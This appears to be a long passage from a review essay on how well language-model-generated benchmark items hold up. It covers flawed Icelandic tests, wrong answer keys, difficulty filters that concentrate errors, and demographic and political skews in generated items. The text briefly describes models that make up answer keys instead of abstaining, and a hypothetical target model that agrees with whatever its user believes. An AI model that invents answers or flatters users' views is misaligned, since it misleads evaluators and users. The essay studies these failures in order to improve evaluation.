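A model can understand a concept in English and still fail to write a good question about it in another language. Generated tests are tempting for smaller languages because few people are available to write items by hand. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir et al., 2026) examines how generated items have affected tests of Icelandic.

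They took random samples of up to 250 items from 12 benchmarks. Three of the researchers, all trained in both Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled each item. "IC" meant incorrect, severely flawed or clearly machine-translated, "F" meant flawed by errors in spelling, grammar or vocabulary, and "OK" meant valid.

Two of the benchmarks, whose questions a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, allow a comparison of items with and without human correction. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions for MultiWikiQA-IS and nobody corrected them. Fewer than half of the sampled items were OK. GPT-4o wrote the questions for IcelandicQA, and people verified the items and corrected them where necessary. Ingimundarson and colleagues judge IcelandicQA much better, although it still contains some invalid items.

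In one uncorrected item, the question is which married couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal, but the accompanying article is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and mentions no Sigurjón. The answer key gives Salvör's parents. The question is readable, so someone who checked only the language would have no reason to reject it. Crowd workers who were told to ignore whether questions were answerable had earlier rated the fluency of 150 Icelandic items from this benchmark at about 2.68 out of 3.

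The two benchmarks had different generators, so human correction may not explain the whole difference. The raters also knew which benchmarks were synthetic, and their labels don't separate false content from bad Icelandic. The raters agreed well on the uncorrected set (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71) and less well on the corrected one (0.54). The study didn't measure how much the flawed items changed model rankings.

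Machine translation differs from writing new items because it only has to preserve a finished item, but it can still damage the item badly. None of the sampled items in the Icelandic version of HellaSwag, a common-sense test, were rated OK, and fewer than 10% of those in the Icelandic MMLU were. Agreement between raters was low for both, and the MMLU sample had only 28 items. Quality also varied between two translations of the same American science test, both made with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, 20% of items were rated OK and 37% severely flawed. In the other, 55% were rated OK and 7% severely flawed, but its errors included turning Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about pasteurization.

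WinoGrande-IS, which people translated and adapted to Iceland, had no severely flawed items in the sample. But reported human involvement isn't enough to prevent errors. Belebele, a reading test, was translated by fluent experts without machine help, according to its developers, yet one Icelandic answer option that should name the country Turkey uses the word for the bird.

### Which concepts are still hard in late 2026?

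Most of the models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before. Models now prove famous open conjectures, and they no longer have much trouble with the ideas in the Newcomb example. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of their decision-theory questions correctly. The questions concern situations like Newcomb's problem, and random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the benchmark.

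Answering decision theory questions is easier than writing them. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the benchmark's 407 questions by hand, and another expert checked every answer. The benchmark separates these from 130 questions about attitudes, such as whether to one-box, which have no objectively correct answers. A model writing the questions would have to make the same distinction.

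Cooper and colleagues used a generator for a consistency test, which checks, for example, that a model doesn't give "A and B" a higher probability than "A". It produced nearly 14,000 items that went through an automated checker. Only the 567 that the researchers also checked and approved themselves count towards the index. The researchers evidently didn't want to rely on the checker alone, though this doesn't mean that the other items were bad.

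Recent generators do well when they have a source text and the questions have definite answers. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had experts independently solve generated problems in machine learning and finance, and found a smaller share of wrong answer keys than the 5% documented in GSM8K and the 6.5% in MMLU, both human-curated. The experts needed 118 hours in total, about 24 minutes per problem, so this kind of checking quickly uses up the time saved by generating the problems.

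*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a similar result for cancer treatment. Two clinicians reviewed 80 items on which the tested models had done very badly, all written from clinical guidelines with a model's help. Both clinicians rejected the answer key for only two items (2.5%, 95% interval 0.7% to 8.7%), even though wrong keys should be unusually common among such items.

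People write bad items too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined apparent mistakes by leading models. In three benchmarks drawn from public sources, auditors attributed 148 of 152 cases to the benchmark or the grading, and the other four to the model. In a set written by experts, removing flawed questions and correcting the grading raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47% to 79%.

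As targets make fewer real mistakes, even a few wrong keys can account for most of the errors that a test records.

The concepts that remain hard, such as power-seeking, are mostly those for which nothing outside the model can settle the answer. No program can determine whether a scheduler who accepts a second wing is power-hungry in the way that a proof checker can reject a false theorem. Cooper and colleagues note that current training depends on reliable feedback, and that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify empirically or mathematically. In their test of judging philosophical and strategic arguments, the best models still score well below the estimated ceiling, which is only about 85 out of 100 because experts disagree. For a trait as loosely defined as power-seeking, some of the apparent errors in an answer key may be disagreements about the concept.

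Models also have difficulty with local knowledge that people rarely write down. An Icelander can tell at once when a question sounds translated, and a hospital manager knows which decisions a scheduler normally makes. The generator is unreliable on such points unless someone puts this knowledge in the seed.

Questions about the target model itself are hard for a generator to answer correctly because the answers depend on the target's design and on how a company has set it up. For example, a generator can't work out by reasoning whether the target can browse the web or hear a user's voice, and its training data may describe older systems. The right answer may also differ between targets, so a single answer key can be wrong for some of them even if the generator was well informed about one.

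### Guessing as a source of wrong keys

A model that can't answer its own question could leave the answer key blank or make up an answer. It is hard to measure directly how often models make up answers, but tests of factual knowledge give some indirect evidence. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often models answer wrongly when they should have declined to answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals.

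The rates vary widely. The lowest on the current test is 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Knowing more facts doesn't remove the problem. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which would be more than half of the questions it failed to get right.

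Generators may guess at keys in the same way, but this is an inference, not a measurement. A generator usually chooses its own questions and can keep to topics it handles well, so fewer than 12% of its keys should be wrong, as the results for finance and cancer treatment suggest. The risk is greater when the developer assigns obscure topics to improve coverage. A wrong key that comes from a misconception will also favour any target model with the same misconception, including the generator itself.

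The pipeline may also encourage guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers give models and their developers a reason to attempt every question. A developer who requests 40 items, each with a key, creates a similar incentive. Permission to abstain may not be enough. Balepur and colleagues allowed their models to reply "IDK" when no valid question existed, but they did so less than 1% of the time.

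## Do model-written tests match human-written ones in validity and difficulty?

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) examined whether generated items are valid and hard enough to distinguish between models. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, they had a language model recreate parts of two human-written reading tests and compared the results with the originals.

CondaQA and DROP both use passages from Wikipedia. CondaQA covers negation, and each question must be about an implication of a negated statement. DROP covers quantities, such as how much more one painting sold for than another.

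CondaQA also has edited passages, which show whether a model is relying on shortcuts. Some edits change the *scope* of a negation, meaning the part of the text it applies to. In one passage, a fire destroys everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. In the edited version, the guitar burns too, so the exception covers only the car. For a question about whether he could play his guitar after the fire, the answer changes from yes to no.

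A paraphrase edit rewords the negation, and an affirmative edit removes it. A bundle is one question with all four versions of its passage, and a model passes only if it answers the question correctly for every version. DROP has compositional edits, which add a reasoning step to a question, and temporal edits, which change the order of events.

### How many generated items were valid

GPT-4-Turbo wrote the new items, and one of the researchers checked them against the original guidelines in batches of 16. For CondaQA, at most 25% of the questions were valid when the model was given the instructions written for crowd workers, compared with 37.5% when it was given new prompts written from scratch. For DROP, the crowd workers' instructions did better, with 62.5% of questions valid compared with 25% for the new prompts.

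The largest improvements came from generating more questions than needed and filtering them. GPT-4-Turbo wrote eight questions per passage, and further model calls rejected those that broke a rule, for example by restating the negation or requiring outside knowledge. In larger final samples, 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. (The main text gives the DROP sample as 100 and the appendix as 115, but only 115 is consistent with 88.7%.) All 16 questions in an earlier batch from the same DROP prompt had been valid, so the small trials overestimated validity.

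Prompting tricks didn't transfer well between the tests. A list of reasoning types helped raise DROP's validity from 43.8% to 75%, but a similar list cut CondaQA's from 81.2% to 37.5%.

Paraphrase and affirmative edits were easy to generate, with 96.5% and 98.2% valid in the final samples. None of the first 16 scope edits were valid, and it took ten rounds of revision to reach 88.6%. It helped to have the model write a question about what the sentence negates, and then change the sentence so that the answer changes. Temporal edits reached 86% validity. Compositional edits remained the hardest, at 65%, because they have to add a real step without becoming incoherent or turning into two questions.

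### Why researchers often preferred the generated versions

Gill and colleagues then showed human-written and generated versions side by side, in random order, to 16 researchers and doctoral students in language processing. The participants chose the version that better fitted the written definition of the question or edit.

The generated versions did about as well as the human-written ones, though each type had only 31 or 32 comparisons. Generated CondaQA questions won 11 and lost 10, and generated paraphrase edits won 10 and lost 6. For DROP's compositional edits, the human-written versions won 11 to 6. The generated versions look stronger in a second analysis that counts only comparisons where the generated version was valid, but this favors them by removing the generator's failures and keeping the human writers' failures.

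Gill and colleagues think the generated versions did well because they were simpler and followed the definitions more closely. Crowd workers had interpreted the definitions in their own ways and added flair. The participants considered 58% of the human-written CondaQA questions valid, compared with 65% of the generated ones.

### Which versions were harder

Gill and colleagues then ran five models on both versions of each test, using only generated items that one author had found valid and whose answer at least two of three crowd workers agreed on. The DROP score measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the key.

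| Model | CondaQA accuracy, human / generated | CondaQA full bundles, human / generated | DROP score, human / generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 61.7 / 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 74.3 / 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 |

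All five models scored higher on the generated questions, so the gap isn't just due to a generator doing well on its own questions. But with only 59 generated CondaQA questions, the standard error of one model's gap is nearly 8 points, and averaging over models reduces the error only a little because they all answer the same questions. When Gill and colleagues repeated the test with a separate chat for every question and passage, GPT-4o's gap shrank from 14 points to 5. The average gap across models was 7 points in the first run and 9 in the second, which suggests that the generated questions are easier but doesn't prove it.

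The gap on DROP is much larger, about 21 points on average, with 66 generated questions. However, the human-written questions in this comparison were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. Gill and colleagues report this check but don't fully explain it. Most of the gap may therefore come from which human-written questions they used.

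DROP's creators accepted only questions that an older reading model couldn't answer, and Gill and colleagues didn't filter the generator's questions this way. Some of the extra difficulty of human-written DROP questions may come from that filter rather than human authorship.

The change in rankings is even weaker evidence. On full CondaQA bundles, Llama-3.3 went from first of five models to last, but there were only 44 generated bundles, and Llama finished just one bundle behind Qwen. With separate chats, it fell only from joint second to fourth. On DROP, the models ranked in the same order on both versions. So the study gives some reason to doubt that a generated test will rank models correctly, but it doesn't show that Llama's true position depends on who wrote the questions.

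### Why a valid item can be easy

One CondaQA passage describes Sigma Octantis, a star that lies more than one degree from the south celestial pole and is barely visible on a clear night. The human-written question is whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. To answer, a model has to use the star's faintness or its distance from the pole. The generated question is whether navigators could rely on the star under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas. Anyone can answer that without the passage, because clouds hide every star.

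The generated question follows the rules, but in the most obvious way. Human-written CondaQA questions were also longer, averaging 27 words compared with 18 for the generated ones, and Gill and colleagues suspect the human-written questions were more creative.

The filters may have made this worse. Gill and colleagues suggest that dividing the task into small steps, each with its own check, may have made the items more valid but less difficult. They didn't test this, but it's plausible. Each filter is a model call, so it will tend to reject questions that are too subtle for the model along with the bad ones. Requiring crowd workers to agree on the answer probably has a similar effect.

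Behavioural items involve the same trade-off. In the hospital example, saying that the scheduler doesn't need the budget makes the key clear, but it also makes the power-seeking option easy to spot. Without that detail, people would disagree about the key.

### Can a generator tell how hard its items are?

If generators could judge difficulty, a developer could request hard items and keep the ones labelled "hard". An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, tested these difficulty labels in two data science courses. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite wrote 378 multiple-choice questions, divided equally into easy, medium and hard. Students answered 311 of them during lectures, giving 7,888 responses.

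The generator's difficulty labels had almost no relation to how often students got the questions wrong (a Spearman correlation of 0.06). But the questions labeled "hard" were longer and more often contained numbers. The labels also correlated 0.90 with the generator's rating of the type of thinking each question required, which didn't predict the students' results either.

The correlation is this low partly because students had just heard the material and all answered about 70% of the questions correctly, which left little variation for any label to predict. A harder exam might show a stronger relationship.

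Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, avoided this problem by using 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, with established difficulty levels. On a held-out set of 217, GPT-5.4 labelled only 4.6% of the hard questions as hard and 57% of them as easy. The older GPT-4.1 labelled 43% of the hard questions correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a capable model fails to identify what students find difficult. Telling GPT-5 to respond as a weak student improved its labels considerably, but they were still far from accurate. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a similar result from Brazil, where ten models underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-item national exam.

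Grades from model judges can't replace results from students. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, An (2026) had two models write new versions of about 1,000 SAT maths questions and then grade both sets on 24 criteria. Both models gave the generated questions slightly higher average scores than the official ones, including for balance of difficulty. No students took the questions, so the scores may only reflect a bias toward model-written text.

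These studies compare a model's judgment with results from people, but a question that is hard for students may be easy for a target model. Developers of an AI test can measure difficulty directly by running models on the items, as most methods for generating hard problems do.

### Building hard problems from easy steps

Simply asking a language model for harder problems works badly. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, tried this with grade-school maths and found errors in 34 of 100 problems. The problems weren't very hard either, as three leading models of the time scored between 82.5% and 88.9%.

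Their alternative, CHASE, starts from a simple problem with a known answer and adds steps to it. Suppose the answer to the first problem is that Jack has 4 pens. The generator adds that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack and asks how many Jill has. The combined problem never states the 4, so the solver has to work it out first. Repeating this produces chains of up to eight steps. Two other models solve each new step, and the pipeline discards the step if either one's answer differs from the key. This check is fairly reliable because each step is easy, even when the whole chain is hard.

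Patel and colleagues also discarded roughly three quarters of the finished problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve. The best of 15 models scored 65.4% on the remaining 500. They used the same approach to generate questions about long documents, where the best score was 63.2%, and programming tasks, where it was 38.2%. They verified the programming answers by running the code, and used a second model to check that the documents contained the required facts and no conflicting ones.

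These scores come from models that are now two years old. Some of the failures may also be due to flawed items, since nobody checked every item by hand, and Patel and colleagues expect that some are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys.

### Why selecting for difficulty collects errors

A filter that removes the problems a model can solve will leave the wrong keys behind. Suppose a share $e$ of the items have wrong keys, and a model answers a share $a$ of the sound items correctly. If the developer keeps only the items that the model "fails", and a wrong key always counts as a failure, the new share of wrong keys is

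$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-a)}.$$

With 3% wrong keys and a model that solves 90% of the sound items, 24% of the remaining items have wrong keys. If the model solves 99%, the figure is 76%. The stronger the model, the more the filter selects for mistakes. (Patel and colleagues' filter is milder, because it keeps some of the solved problems.)

The same thing happens when developers train a generator to write hard problems. If the reward is only the failure rate of a second model, the *solver*, an unanswerable problem earns the maximum reward. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a verifier. The generator's reward is the solver's failure rate if the verifier accepts the problem and its answer key, and zero otherwise.

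Integrals suit this method because they are much easier to check than to solve. The generator supplies a function and its integral, and software differentiates the integral to see whether it gives back the function. For example, dividing $x-\arctan x$ by $1+x^2$ and differentiating the result produces this problem:

$$\int \frac{-x^2+2x\arctan x}{(1+x^2)^2}\,dx$$

A solver trained on such problems improved from 28.8% to 51.0% on a set of competition integrals. An earlier method, which treats the solver's most common answer as correct, never got above 31.9%. This is evidence that the problems are good training material, but a test has to meet a higher standard. For general maths, Lai and colleagues had to use a language model as the verifier, which they acknowledge is less accurate.

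### Disguising problems and aiming at weaknesses

Another method keeps the underlying problem and its answer but changes the wording. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) started with standard computing problems, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept rewriting them as unfamiliar real-life stories until a panel of four models failed to solve them. A program with the correct solution had to reproduce the answer to every example in the rewrite, and a model outside the panel had to solve the rewrite.

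Twelve other models did worse on the rewritten problems, with average accuracy falling from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems with fast solutions and from 61.4% to 41.9% on those with no known fast solution. People compared 480 rewrites with the originals and found 20 (4.2%) that changed the task or introduced an error. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20, but a similar share of the unchecked items in the 2,114-item benchmark are probably flawed.

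Wrong answer keys at that rate can't explain drops of 20 to 30 points, but some of the difficulty isn't the kind the test should measure. On the problems without fast solutions, crashes caused 44% of the failures. Across the benchmark, nearly half of the crashes came from malformed code, such as programs that broke off early or had ordinary prose mixed in.

A generator can also target a model's known weaknesses. In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) collected problems that Llama-3.3-70B failed five times in a row, used another model to hypothesize which skills were responsible for the failures, and generated new problems on those skills. Llama solved 45% of the new problems on divisibility and related topics, compared with 77% on the original benchmark.

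That was the best of ten attempts, each with only 20 problems. Llama solved at least 90% of the problems in six of them. Fu and colleagues also used Llama as the generator, and it wrote more flawed problems on the topics where it was weakest. They got their answer keys from three stronger models and checked them by hand.

Models can write hard and mostly valid test items when a program can check the answers. Three experts reviewed 300 tasks from *CreativeBench* (2026), a set of generated programming tasks, and accepted 89.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed only about half of the tasks. Even if it failed every invalid task, those would explain less than a quarter of its failures. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates questions that require web browsing and calculation, computes the answers with a program, and discards questions that its own generator can solve.

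Without such a program, harder problems are also harder to verify. *CHIMERA* (2026), a set of generated training problems, had no large-scale human review because many of the problems require specialist knowledge. In *ActuBench* (2026), which covers actuarial exams, a separate verifier model flagged more than 60% of the generated items for repair.

A developer could try to make a power-seeking test more sensitive by keeping only the scenarios in which a model chooses the power-seeking option. Some of these would reveal a real tendency, but without a program to check the answer keys, the selection would also favour scenarios whose keys are reversed and scenarios where accepting more control is responsible.

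## Which social and political biases enter generated items?

A set of items can give a misleading result even if every item is valid and has the correct answer key, because the mix of items can be at fault. Developers often leave that mix to the generator.

When a language model writes a test of whether a model treats loan applicants fairly, social bias can enter through the choice of applicants, such as how many are women or immigrants, and through the jobs, incomes and ways of speaking they are given. Political bias can enter through questions that take an opinion for granted, such as "Why do banks keep failing poor neighbourhoods?", which presupposes that they do.

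Bias can enter generated items in three ways, and each affects the score differently. If a group rarely appears, the test gives only a rough estimate for that group, and the overall score mostly reflects the other groups. If groups appear in different circumstances, the tested model's response to the circumstances can look like a response to the group. If the questions lean left, a model that tends to agree with its users will seem to lean left too.

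### A bias that comes only from the items

Suppose a target approves 90% of high-income applicants and 50% of low-income ones, and ignores which group they belong to. The generator makes 80% of its group A applicants high-income, but only 40% of those in group B. The approval rates are then

$$A:\ 0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.5=82\%$$

$$B:\ 0.4\times 0.9+0.6\times 0.5=66\%$$

A developer would report a 16-point bias against group B in a model that has none. Generating more applicants, or equal numbers from each group, wouldn't help because incomes would still differ between the groups.

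More generally, let $x$ stand for an applicant's circumstances, $P(x|A)$ for the share of group A's items that have those circumstances, and $a_A(x)$ for the target's approval rate on them. The gap between the groups is

$$\sum_x \big[P(x|A)-P(x|B)\big]\,a_B(x)+\sum_x P(x|A)\,\big[a_A(x)-a_B(x)\big].$$

The left-hand sum comes from the items, and the right-hand sum comes from how the target treats the groups. In the loan example, the right-hand sum is zero. The two sums can also cancel. If the target approved group A 16 percentage points less often than group B at every income, both groups would be approved 66% of the time, and the test would not detect the discrimination.

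Paired items remove the part of the gap that comes from the items. The developer writes two versions of each applicant that differ only in group, so both groups have the same incomes. If 60% of the pairs are high-income, the target approves 74% of each group and the gap is zero.

### Who appears

The best evidence on which groups appear in generated items comes from medicine, where published figures show how common a disease is in each group. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 short patient cases for each of 18 diseases and compared the patients' demographics with US figures.

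GPT-4 tended to exaggerate real differences in how common diseases are among demographic groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of the 1,000 cases it wrote, and a Black woman in 810. For diseases that affect the sexes about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it made too many of the patients men. It generally included too few Hispanic and Asian patients, but too many in cases of tuberculosis and hepatitis B.

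A diagnostic test built from these cases would include only 34 sarcoidosis patients who weren't recorded as Black. If the target diagnosed about 60% of them correctly, the standard error of that accuracy estimate would be more than 8 percentage points. A target could also get 81% of the sarcoidosis items right by giving that diagnosis to every Black woman, although it would then misdiagnose Black women with other diseases.

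More recent models don't seem to have fixed the problem. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models that are now nearly two years old. For o3-mini, the share of at least one racial group was more than 20 percentage points off the US figure in 14 of the 18 diseases, compared with 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-4. The paper took its GPT-4 figures from the earlier study instead of running the model again, so the increase may not mean much, but there is no sign of improvement.

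*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) found some improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. GPT-4 wrote too many male patients for 14 of 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o did so for 11, by an average of 19 points, and wrote too many female patients for the other four. Even so, 93% of GPT-4o's heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61% of real patients.

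The skew appears even when the prompt doesn't name a disease. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) asked two small OpenAI models to generate 250 UK patients each. The patients' age, sex and ethnicity distributions differed from the census, and the very young and the old were missing.

The skew may arise partly because the models write typical cases. If 60% of the people with a disease are women, a woman is a sensible choice for a single example. But a model that makes this choice in 1,000 separate calls produces 1,000 female patients. Docking and colleagues found some support for this explanation in 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The model wrote that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group and picked a patient from that group, without accounting for how much more prevalent it was. The researchers suggest that reasoning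 may even make the skew worse.

Generated text can also favor some regions over others. For *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023), Yu, Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write news articles in the style of the New York Times. A classifier placed 68% of them in North America and 0.7% in Africa. This was training data, but a test generated with the same instructions would have the same gap. In *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), ten models answered 100 forced-choice questions, and the most biased model scored nearly four times as high as the least biased. That study covers only how models answer questions, and a model that answers evenly might still set most of its stories in the United States.

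### What the people are like

Accurate demographics don't prevent bias in the other traits that a model gives an imaginary person. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million *personas* (descriptions of imaginary people) and had language models answer survey questions in character. Developers use similar descriptions for the simulated users in scenario tests.

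The simplest personas contained only age, sex, race and state, which the researchers drew from US census data without using a model. The second type added objective details such as education and occupation, which a model chose from fixed categories. The third type also included subjective details such as politics and hobbies. For the fourth, a model wrote a free-form description.

The more of a persona's description the models wrote, the further left the simulated votes moved. Personas based only on census data came closest to real election results. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions freely, every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. As the models wrote more, the personas also increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap, less environmentally friendly one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

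The same model can answer for all four types, so its own political bias can't fully explain the shift. The pattern also held when one model wrote the personas and another answered. But a left-leaning model might read more into a long description than a short one, so the text and the answering model probably both contribute. Yi-34B, a model outside the main comparison, leaned strongly to the right, so the direction isn't universal.

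Li and colleagues found that the descriptions became more positive as they grew longer. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, and the descriptions contained little about hardship. A test of how a model treats users in trouble would need descriptions of such people, which these generators rarely write.

Simulated people can also be more depressed than real people. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), four models simulated people filling in a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every demographic group that the researchers could compare with national data. If a developer tested a mental health chatbot on these simulated patients, the chatbot would probably recommend treatment too often even if it worked correctly. Matching the patients' demographics to the census wouldn't help, because the inflation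 affects every group.

Models also infer demographics from personality traits. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models received only a person's answers to a personality test and had to supply details such as gender, occupation and politics. The people they described were disproportionately "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

The settings may also be narrow. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of generated teaching cases, describes a set of scenarios about older patients that mostly took place in a hospital or a primary care office. Evaluators would learn little from such a set about how a model would advise someone caring for a parent at home.

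### Which way the questions lean

Political tests are especially vulnerable to slanted questions. For example, a target that agrees with whatever its user seems to believe would give three times as many left-wing answers as right-wing ones if 60 of 100 questions leaned left, 20 leaned right and 20 were neutral. If the left and right counts were swapped, it would look conservative, and with only neutral questions it would look balanced. Its real fault in all three cases is that it agrees with everyone.

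Gupta and colleagues measured how much the slant depends on the generator's setup when they tested Bloom, the scenario-writing tool. Using the definition of political bias in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), they had Claude Opus 4.1 write 100 single-turn scenarios. Another model labelled each scenario by topic, question type and political charge, the last on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly Democratic. The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time and ran each version three times.

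| Change to the setup | Effect on the questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as generator | Almost all neutral, mostly about policy |
| Grok 4 as generator | More Democratic-leaning than from any other model |
| Kimi K2 as generator | Many more conservative-leaning, mostly about policy |
| Web search, with links to both US parties' websites | Mostly neutral and about policy |
| Two charged examples, one from each side | More charged in both directions |

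A set of questions can be politically balanced and still contain strongly partisan questions. Including one example from each side kept the set from favoring either side but made the questions more partisan overall. Web search made them less partisan, but the instructions also linked the generator to the party platforms, and those links may have mattered more than the search itself.

The evidence on reasoning is contradictory. According to the main text, the generator's reasoning effort made no meaningful difference, but the appendix reports an almost perfect political balance when reasoning was turned off. None of the setups produced many questions about culture.

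Gupta and colleagues report how the questions changed but not how much this changed a target's bias score. A model with a short prompt also assigned the labels, and a biased labeller could misjudge what counts as neutral. Still, two developers could start from the same definition of political bias and produce very different tests. A developer who reports a political bias score should therefore also report how many questions leaned each way.

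Pairing the questions is one way to control the slant. Since February 2025, Anthropic has assessed its models with "Paired Prompts", which compare a model's responses to requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. For example, a tester might ask for one essay in favour of a wealth tax and another against it. A model that agrees with everyone would look even-handed, which is a fair description of its politics, but the comparison would not reveal its habit of agreeing. These pairs are also less closely matched than the loan pairs, because the two requests differ by more than a word and somebody has to decide what the fair opposite of a political view is.

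### What paired items find, and what they miss

Researchers have used paired items to find differences in how models treat people. Krieger and colleagues took 50 real patient notes, made a male and a female version of each, and asked GPT-4o for a diagnosis 100 times per version. Accuracy differed significantly between the two versions in 11 of the 50 cases, and was lower for the woman in eight of those. Most of the differences were small, but in one case of abdominal aortic aneurysm, GPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis almost three places lower for the woman than for the man.

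The effect on a newer group of models depended on the prompt. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each in eight combinations of race and sex. There were ten significant differences between groups with a basic prompt, and none when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. A lack of significant differences doesn't prove equal treatment, but the change between prompts means that a result from paired items applies only to a model with a particular prompt.

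A generator can write the part that paired items share. For *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, OpenAI's o1 wrote 100 clinic cases, which two senior specialists reviewed. Each case appeared once without social details and in 33 versions with them, and ten models answered the same four questions about every version. Any skew in the medical content affects all versions of a case equally.

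A program can swap a word such as "man" for "woman" more safely than the generator can, because a model that rewrites the item may alter something else. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom can't guarantee that two test cases will differ by exactly one word. The program's output still needs checking, because changing "man" to "woman" can leave a "he" that no longer matches, and the reverse change can produce an item about a pregnant man.

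Even when the two items in each pair differ only in the applicant's group, the pairs can reveal bias only in the cases they cover. Suppose the model being tested treats high-income applicants from both groups equally but approves 50% of low-income applicants from group A and 30% from group B. The measured gap is 4 percentage points if 80% of the pairs describe high-income applicants, and 12 points if 40% do. If the generator writes only high-income applicants, the measured gap is zero.

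Averages can also hide bias. Zack and colleagues varied race and gender in 19 teaching cases, and GPT-4's ranking of the correct diagnosis changed significantly in seven of them. But no group did worse across all the cases, so each group's average score could have looked fair. In a case of glandular fever, GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first for every white patient, but for only 64% of Hispanic men and 64% of Asian men. For the rest of these men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

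Pairs that differ in a label such as "Black" or "white" also miss bias that other cues trigger. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of emergency care, cites earlier work in which models showed covert bias against people who spoke African American English. To test for this bias, the developer would have to vary the dialect, which is much harder without changing anything else.

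A developer who compares only final answers will miss bias in the explanations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model may give the same diagnosis but add assumptions about whether the patient will take the medicine or is exaggerating the pain. A loan model could likewise approve two applicants but describe one as a risk.

Pairs also don't explain why a difference arose, as *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* notes. A doctor might have good reason to consider a patient's sex, since some diseases are more common in women. Pairs also can't show whether a rule that ignores group membership is fair. If group B is poorer in real life, the income rule in the loan example will give its members fewer loans, which some people would call discrimination and others wouldn't. Paired items don't capture this difference in loans because they hold income constant.

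### When a biased model writes the bias test

Generators can also write tests of social bias, which creates a circular problem. If a model treats a stereotype as ordinary fact, it may not think of testing for it. GPT-4o, for example, made nearly all its heart attack patients men. Asked to list stereotypes about gender, it might mention nurses and engineers but overlook heart patients. A target that learned from similar text would probably share the assumption, and the test would never reveal it. (A generator's advantage on its own test is a related problem.)

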